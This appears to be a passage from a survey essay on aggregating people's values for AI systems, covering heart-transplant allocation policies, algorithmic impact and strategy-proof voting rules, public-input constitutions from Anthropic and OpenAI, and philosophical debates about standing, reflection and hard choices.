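| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival among patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients given a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
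| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Averaged utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible utility | | **0.66** | **0.92** | **0.95** | 1 |

The optimised policy beats the current one on everything except distance, so most sets of weights would favour it. The choice between the two hardly depends on how the weights are normalised. The years gained are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived after a different decision.

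The scores of 0.95 and 0.66 are harder to interpret because they measure each policy by averaged utility, which only one of the policies was designed to maximise. They also depend on where the utility scales start. Adding 0.2 to every utility would give the same policies scores of 0.96 and 0.76.

The greedy policy uses none of the survey answers and still achieves most of the rise in utility (0.122 of 0.133). Using the answers mainly helped disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients, but reduced the benefit by about a tenth of a year of life per heart.

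Averaging matters for that trade-off because a respondent who cared only about years of life would prefer the greedy policy, while one who cared only about distance would keep the current one. Respondents differed considerably. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have given it far more weight than the rest. The patients with most to lose are those who would receive a heart under the current policy but not under the new one, and the averages in the table do not show who they are.

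### The impact of a model

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much each person gains or loses from a model. It too assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, and that the model repeatedly chooses between two options.

Suppose a charity's software decides who receives donated food, and two kinds of decision come up equally often. In the first, one recipient is 2 points needier than the other but 1 point further away. In the second, one is 1 point needier but 2 points further away. Ana gives need a weight of 3 and closeness a weight of 1, Ben gives both a weight of 1, and Cal gives need a weight of 1 and closeness a weight of 3. The table shows how much Ana, Ben and Cal each gain, by their own weights, if the software picks the needier recipient instead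 of the closer one.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 5 | 1 | −1 | **+5** |
| Second decision | 1 | −1 | −5 | **−5** |

To maximise total utility, the software should pick the needier recipient in the first decision and the closer one in the second. Compared with tossing a coin every time, the average recipient is then 0.25 points needier and 0.25 points closer. This pair of numbers is what Wojtowicz and colleagues call the model's impact. In general, it is the average over decisions of

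(probability of choosing the first option − ½) × (difference between the options' features).

Each person's welfare is the sum of the model's impacts, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it, so Ana gets 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 1, Ben gets 0.5 and Cal gets 1. Each person is equally well off under two models with the same impacts, even if the models work differently internally.

Working with impacts simplifies the mathematics because welfare is a weighted sum of the numbers in the impact, whereas it depends on a model's parameters in a complicated way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so a designer can find the best one by linear programming. They also prove that a model can achieve any impact inside the shape with some setting of its parameters, and can come as close as desired to any impact on the edge.

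### Exaggeration and protection from harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's weights with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which inconsistent choices imply small differences in utility, so people who answer more consistently get larger weights and more influence over the total. This is another interpersonal comparison, and it is open to abuse. Suppose Ana answers so consistently that her estimated weights are seven times as large, at 21 and 7. The table shows the results of four rules if these weights are correct.

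| Rule | Needier recipient chosen in the first decision | Needier recipient chosen in the second decision | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 100% | 10.5 | 0 | **−1.5** | 9.0 |
| Largest total with nobody below zero | 100% | 40% | 8.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 8.7 |
| Majority vote on each decision | 100% | 0% | 7.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Random dictator | 67% | 33% | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

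Choosing the largest total now leaves Cal worse off than tossing a coin would. If Ana's true weights are still 3 and 1, exaggerating has also raised her true welfare from 1 to 1.5.

The second rule maximises the total, provided that nobody does worse than they would with coin tosses. This has the same effect as multiplying Cal's utility by 1.2, which makes the second decision a tie and lets the software divide its choices between the options. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a minimum level of welfare always has the effect of giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. A designer can also raise the minimum until it protects the worst-off person as much as possible.

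The last two rules ignore the size of people's weights, so exaggerating them is pointless. The random-dictator rule picks a person at random for each decision and decides as that person would. A single model can replace the lottery by choosing each option with the same probability as the lottery would.

A majority vote on each decision is also strategy-proof, though it has no dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out because it assumes that people may rank the possible results in any order. Here each decision has two options and a person's welfare is the sum of what they get from each decision, so nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any rule is strategy-proof in this setting if it settles each decision separately and never counts a vote for an option against that option.

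They also compare these rules with ordinary reward training on pooled comparisons. If people make the same kinds of decision in training as the model makes later, this training has the same effect as picking an annotator at random for each decision and copying an answer that annotator would give.

### Four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues used other researchers' data to calculate the impact of these rules. Participants in those studies had chosen between two kidney patients, two recipients of donated food, two chatbot responses, or two groups of characters in a trolley problem, where saving one group means letting the other die. The table shows how much total welfare would fall if a random dictator rule replaced the rule that maximises total welfare.

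| Data | Participants | Average majority on a decision | Welfare lost | Choices predicted by the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | People who compared about 400 pairs of patients each | 83% | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 2,387 annotators from five countries | 80% | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 19 stakeholders of the charity 412 Food Rescue | 76% | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | Website visitors who answered 100 to 500 questions | 70.5% | 41.8% | 60.1% |

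The loss is larger where people disagree more. In the kidney and food data, participants mostly agreed on which features counted in a recipient's favour and differed over how much. In the other two datasets, they often also disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against.

In theory, a random dictator can lose almost all the available welfare when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. None of the four sets had that structure. The trolley figure may exaggerate the real disagreement, because the fitted weights predicted those choices only slightly better than chance, and errors in estimating people's weights look like differences between people.

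On the chatbot data, choosing the largest total, using a random dictator and pooled reward training each left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Guaranteeing a minimum level of welfare prevented this by design, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose towards the coin-toss level. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences, so everyone else would have been better off if those people had not taken part. When people's choices were highly consistent, the random dictator spread welfare most evenly in all four sets.

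The assumption of weighted sums held up fairly well. Adding squared terms clearly improved predictions only for kidneys, raising accuracy from 87.8 to 89.1 per cent, and a model without those terms would have lost only about 1 per cent of welfare. People were not perfectly consistent either, changing their choice 6.9 per cent of the time when the same pair of kidney patients came up again.

### A constitution from the public

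Unlike transplant outcomes, most views about how a chatbot should behave are not expressed in numbers. Projects that asked the public about chatbots have mostly looked for rules that people share instead of measuring how much each person cares.

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). They recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the recruitment and how they used the answers.

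Participants used Polis, a website where people add short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on them. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, unclear or impossible to put into practice, which left 275.

Polis then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, and set the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that 86 per cent of each group agrees with scores about 0.74 and passes. If 95 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other agree, it scores about 0.67 and fails. It would fail even if the first group contained nine-tenths of the participants, so that 92.5 per cent of all participants agreed.

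Like the Nash product, this score protects a small group from a large one. But it counts only how many people agree, so a rule that matters greatly to one group scores no higher than a platitude with the same level of agreement. The result also depends on how many groups the software finds. With three groups instead of two, 86 per cent agreement in each would give a score of 0.64, and the statement would fail.

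Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off so that they could fairly compare the public's statements with Anthropic's constitution, the written list of principles on which it already trained its Claude models. The constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. Fewer than half of the statements passed.

Participants agreed about most things. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. If a rule divided the two groups, neither it nor its opposite could enter the constitution, so people who wanted either one did not get it.

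Huang and colleagues reworded the chosen statements as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model with the public's constitution and another with Anthropic's, keeping the training otherwise identical. The training method, Constitutional AI, uses a language model to judge responses against the written principles, in place of some human judgements.

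About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The two resulting models performed about equally well on mathematics and language tasks. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. It was also more willing to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

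On political questions, the public's model matched American opinion less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because that model declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality. People may want a chatbot to be neutral instead of sharing their views, so a match with public opinion is a poor test of whether a model follows the public's rules, and Huang and colleagues had no direct test of that.

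### Public views on OpenAI's rules

People may accept a general rule and still disagree about what it requires in a particular conversation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a project in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, judged responses to prompts for which the best response was debatable. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English.

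The study tested the Model Spec, in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Since participants had not read it, OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec matched participants' views, because the model had been trained on human preferences and may have relied on them where the Spec was vague.

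OpenAI turned the differences into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model suggested new wording and kept it if it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this.

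OpenAI considered only proposals based on preferences that participants widely shared, and left disagreements among participants for later research. Its staff then reviewed the proposals against its safety policy and product plans, and for risks that people judging single conversations might not consider. OpenAI was less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec.

OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase, it did not adopt two popular requests, one for political content tailored to particular audiences and one for erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI was concerned that tailored political content could enable targeted persuasion on a large scale, a danger that nobody can see in a single response.

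So OpenAI could use its own judgement to override even a preference that most participants shared. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it acknowledged that a heavily automated process might not seem legitimate enough.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers followed this up with a method for finding out why people prefer one response to another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected explicit criteria for good responses to contested prompts. Scores based on these criteria predicted people's rankings of responses that had not been used to develop the scores, and revealed differences in behaviour among GPT-5 family models. The method is a prototype for measuring models, not a procedure for changing the Spec. But the published data include individual rankings and reasons, so other researchers can combine them by a different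 rule, as Holliday and colleagues did when they compared training methods.

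## Arguments about whose values a shared system should serve

Anyone who builds a system from people's values has to decide whose values to collect. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing. The heart-transplant survey went to academics, not to patients. Anthropic's public-input project left out Americans who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's left out anyone who couldn't read English. Before collecting any views, a designer who wants a system to follow society's views has to decide who has standing, how to measure their views, and how to combine them.

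### Why no rule can choose its own voters

Baum's main example is a driverless car, which can go faster to suit its occupants or use less energy to suit almost everyone else. In one study, programming alone changed cars' energy efficiency by 13 per cent. A car that learns how to drive from its occupants gives standing only to them.

An aggregation rule can't settle who has standing, because its input is already a list of particular people's rankings. Suppose 40 residents of a town ride in driverless cars and want them to go fast, while the other 60 want them to go slowly. The town has to decide whether only riders or all residents should vote on the speed. A majority vote on that question would confirm whichever electorate held it. Riders voting alone would keep the vote to themselves and choose fast cars, while all 100 residents voting together would give everyone a vote and choose slow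 ones.

In other cases it confirms neither. For example, a village doctor might want all the villagers to vote on the clinic's software, while most villagers would rather leave the choice to the doctor. Baum's historical example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote among men.

Many of those a shared system affects cannot vote. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Robots that manage livestock might treat the animals better if they learned from the animals' behaviour as well as from farmers. If AI systems' own values also counted, anyone who ran 10,001 copies of one could outvote a town of 10,000 people. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could also bias the result by changing who makes up society, through fertility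 policy or genocide.

How people's values are measured can matter as much as whose values are counted. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found discount rates from −6 per cent to infinity. At −6 per cent a year, a loss of 100 in ten years counts as 186 today. At 10 per cent it counts as 39, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. Some of this range reflects differences in what people were valuing, but much of it seems to come from how the studies measured those values.

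A designer also has to choose between watching what people do and asking what they think is right. The two methods give different answers for an environmentalist who drives fast. The wording of the question may matter too. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) builds on research showing that people don't always judge AI systems as they judge humans, so "What should a driver do?" and "What should a driverless car do?" may get different answers.

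Combining people's values is hardest when they refuse to trade off some of those values. One person may believe that excessive pollution is never acceptable, and another that restricting how people drive is never acceptable. If a designer gives both values infinite weight, the system cannot choose between them, but any finite weight misrepresents what these people believe.

Baum concludes that designers cannot avoid ethical decisions by leaving them to the AI or to society. Programming a fixed moral theory doesn't avoid them either, since a utilitarian designer still has to decide whether future people count. Some procedures are still less arbitrary than others. Baum accepts that asking people can reduce how much designers impose their own views, which is a good reason to ask a wide range of people.

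### Combining preferences by an explicit rule

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory should guide how developers deal with conflicting feedback. A good argument for this is that training on many annotators' judgements already combines them by some rule, usually one that nobody chose for its fairness. Developers who choose the rule deliberately can at least state it and defend it.

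*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious argument based on Harsanyi's theorem. If the theorem's conditions hold for the system and the people it serves, the system must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The weights are equal under Harsanyi's impartial observer argument.

People will also disagree about which voting rule to use. In the earlier tally of 100 members, the Borda count picked X, although 55 members preferred Y. Those 55 have a reason to support majority rule, and the other 45 the Borda count. A majority vote between the two rules would favour the 55, but the 45 need not accept that a majority should choose the rule. Choosing a rule before anyone knows which decisions will come up helps, though people who expect always to be in the minority will still want more protection than the others want to give them.

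Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the right rule for combining people's answers depends on what they were asked. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers is a reasonable way to estimate enjoyment. But it doesn't settle whether the model should write the stories, and copyright holders might deserve a veto. If most annotators fail to notice a demeaning stereotype, the answers of the people it demeans may deserve more weight.

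These examples support using different rules for different purposes, which is compatible with Conitzer's proposal. They are a stronger objection to the idea of one powerful system that maximises everyone's combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that such a system would concentrate immense power, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building it would have an incentive to make it impartial.

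### Principles that different people can accept

Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to identify the true morality. He drew on John Rawls, who expected reasonable people in a free society to keep disagreeing about religion and ethics. If Rawls is right, a shared system that follows one group's doctrine imposes it on everyone else. A fairer principle might be one that many doctrines already support, such as respect for human rights, or one that people would choose behind a veil of ignorance.

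People who agree on a method may still disagree on principles. For example, Harsanyi and Rawls imagined similar impartial choices but drew different principles from them.

The principles that everyone accepts may also be too vague to settle what a system should do, like some incompletely theorized agreements. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. The principle "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers, so people who all accept it may want different responses.

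Shared principles are therefore more useful for ruling out conduct that nearly every doctrine condemns than for handling the requests on which OpenAI's participants disagreed.

### Standards for a role

People can judge a referee or a bus driver without agreeing on everything that makes a life good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose treating AI systems the same way. Each kind of system would follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by its stakeholders.

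Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that much existing training already resembles what they propose, since annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. The researchers suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and respects the values behind a request as well as the request itself. When options are hard to compare, it informs the person and leaves the choice to them. It also refuses to harm others.

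Negotiators would need only to find rules that each of them could accept, without measuring everyone's gains and losses in a common unit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if the negotiators still disagree, the system could follow the rules they would hypothetically agree on, or each party could run its own system where this hardly affects others.

But somebody has to decide what people would agree on, and who counts as a stakeholder. Separate systems don't solve the problem when one party's system harms another party. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that disagreement in such cases could lead to conflict or exploitation, and hope that the parties will at least agree on minimal safety standards. The proposal is therefore weakest when a collective decision is most needed. It still has an advantage over adding up preferences, since agreeing on a few prohibitions is probably easier than agreeing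 on how to weigh everyone's interests.

Edelman and colleagues want negotiators to work with better information than preferences or slogans. A preference records what someone chose but not why, so a compulsive habit can look like a deeply held value. A phrase such as "Family Values" may express a considered position or just loyalty to a political side. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", which set conditions for what counts as a value and represent how values support one another.

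In one such project, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether a response was kind or supportive, instead of recording whether they were for or against abortion. People who disagree about abortion might agree on many of these considerations.

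Edelman and colleagues compare these conditions to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not what it can express. The comparison is not entirely convincing. They list "follow Biblical teachings" among the blanket ideological statements whose underlying values the interview is meant to uncover, but for some believers, obeying scripture is itself part of living well. A filter that accepts kindness and rejects obedience therefore favors some values over others. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

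### Letting each user decide

A shared system may not need shared values. If one user wants blunt criticism and another wants encouragement, a chatbot can give each what they want. Most such requests mainly affect the person who makes them, so there is no reason to decide them collectively.

This argument fails when users affect each other. Suppose 100 residents each own a driverless car. Driving fast is worth €10 a week to the owner, but the pollution from each fast car costs every resident, including its owner, 20 cents a week. An owner who switches to driving fast gains €9.80, whatever the others do. If everyone switches, each gains €10 and loses €20. Each car does what its owner asks, but the owners are all €10 a week worse off than if every car went slowly. Agreeing on a speed limit is a collective choice, but an easy one because everyone gains. The choice becomes harder if some residents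 have no car, or if some value speed much more than others.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives an example in which power is more unequal. When police departments use software trained on biased arrest records, the neighbourhoods it harms most have the least opportunity to correct it. The software may do what the police want and still be badly aligned with the people they police. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and regards this as a question for institutions as well as engineers.

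Users could still decide within limits, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend for assistants. That seems right for tone or style, but users will disagree about where the limits should be, so the limits need a justification other than users' choices.

### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and "had grown up farther together". His reason was that people's present wishes contain mistakes and contradictions they would want to correct. He also thought programmers shouldn't put their own answers into the system, because they deserve no larger say than anyone else.

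Reflection can remove a contradiction in more than one way. Two people who each believe that only happiness matters and that lying is always wrong have to give up at least one of these beliefs, and they might give up different ones. Designers also have to decide whether the imagined reflection takes place alone or in a group, and when it stops. Yudkowsky favoured a group because social life encourages kindness. Baum replies that groups also suffer from groupthink and favouritism, and that philosophers have done much of their best moral thinking in solitude.

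Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. This seems worse to Baum than the common-sense view Benatar presumably started with. But one philosopher's conclusion is weak evidence of what everyone would conclude, and common sense can't be the final test of a procedure meant to correct it.

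If people's wishes still conflict after reflection, the system has to weigh them or do nothing. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. If the system simply added up strengths, this would require each person in the smaller group to care at least six times as much as each person in the larger one. That comparison depends on how each person's preferences are scaled, and changing the scale can reverse the result. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is safer but gives no guidance on the remaining disputes.

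### Letting developers write the values

Somebody has to answer Baum's three questions, and a developer that publishes its answers gives critics something specific to criticise. Anthropic does this in its constitution, and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Under the Spec, businesses that build on OpenAI's models, and then their users, can change many default behaviours but not the highest-ranking rules. A company can also revise such a document much faster than all its stakeholders could negotiate a new one.

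In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutional AI. They argue that when reasonable people disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe a controversial answer or enough political authority to act on it. The criticism therefore applies both to developers who consult the public, as OpenAI did, and to those who write and publish their own rules.

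Developers are answerable only if someone outside the company can make them change the rules. Competition provides some pressure, but only from customers, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even developers with a social mission have to raise capital. LaCroix wants institutions through which affected communities can contest a system's objectives.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has followed its document. Edelman and colleagues point out that after a harmful response, developers may not know whether the problem lay in how the model interpreted "helpful", "safe" or the way the two interact. If they add a clause about safety, the model might start refusing all medical questions. This is a reason to test models against their documents, but not to stop publishing them, because even a vague document is easier to challenge than an unpublished one.

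### Should a system recognise hard choices?

Whoever's values a system follows, some of its choices may have no best option. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par" without being equally good, and she thinks that current AI is designed as if this never happened. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a talk she gave in February 2025. A machine that compares A with B ranks one of them first or rates them equal, and if they are on a par, all three answers are wrong. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang argues that the three usual relations (more, less and equal) suit lengths and weights but not values.

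Chang's *Human in the Loop!* proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and leave them to people. Someone who is merely uncertain which option is better may toss a coin, but Chang holds that when two options are on a par, the way they compare never justifies a coin toss. A person can instead commit to one of them. Committing to Harry, for example, can make him the best life partner for someone, although he was not the best before. A machine might predict that commitment, but if the person never makes it, the machine will be acting on values the person doesn't have. *The Parity Model*, from the Oxford Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded project that Chang now leads to design systems on this basis.

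The philosopher Kangyu Wang, in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), agrees that systems built to optimise cannot identify hard choices. A weighted sum always ranks one option above the other or makes them equal. A system could instead list every option that no other option beats in all respects, but that list would include pairs that are easy to choose between, such as preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake.

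Training data do little to show whether people prefer one option, consider the options equal, or find them hard to compare. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, or may have found the choice hard and picked at random. The heart-transplant survey let people answer that two policies were too close to call, but that answer could mean that the policies were equal or that they were hard to compare.

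But Wang rejects Chang's remedy as a general rule. A driverless car that stopped to consult someone about every hard choice would be dangerous. People have also long accepted decisions from ordinary software that cannot recognise hard choices, so Chang needs to explain why AI should have to. Chang also doesn't distinguish systems that make choices from language models that give advice, and these models will readily describe a choice as hard. Wang thinks such a model is only predicting what people say, but a reliable prediction might be enough for a user who wants advice.

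Wang suggests giving a system several sets of weights and having it prefer an option only when every set favours that option. Suppose Barcelona scores 4 for cost and 8 for architecture, Lisbon scores 4 for architecture, and a traveller thinks cost could reasonably get either 45 or 55 per cent of the weight.

| Lisbon's score for cost | With 45% on cost (Lisbon, Barcelona) | With 55% on cost (Lisbon, Barcelona) | Result |
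|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.80, **6.20** | **6.20**, 5.80 | Hard choice |
| 8.2 | 5.89, **6.20** | **6.31**, 5.80 | Hard choice |
| 9 | **6.25**, 6.20 | **6.75**, 5.80 | Lisbon |

Making Lisbon slightly cheaper doesn't settle the choice, which is what the small-improvement argument requires, but making it much cheaper does. Wang has not tested the idea in a working system.

This is the unanimity rule again, with sets of weights in place of members, so somebody has to decide which sets to include. The more the sets differ, the more choices the system classifies as hard. The sets could all be ones that a single traveller finds reasonable, or they could come from different people. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik draw a similar distinction between moral aggregation and social aggregation in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. The software would report a hard choice in both cases,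 but one person could settle only the traveller's own conflict by making a commitment.

Once a system has identified a hard choice, it can ask a person, pick at random or change its own priorities until one option ranks highest. Wang thinks random choice is fine for choosing a holiday but often inappropriate when much is at stake. Wang also thinks that no existing system can revise its objectives as freely as a person can, and that the goals of a system that could would be harder to keep in line with ours.

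When a shared system finds two options on a par, Chang's proposal would require a human decision, but it doesn't determine who should make it. If software for allocating hearts found two patients on a par and stopped, a doctor might commit to the younger patient, while a hospital committee might commit to the one who had waited longer.
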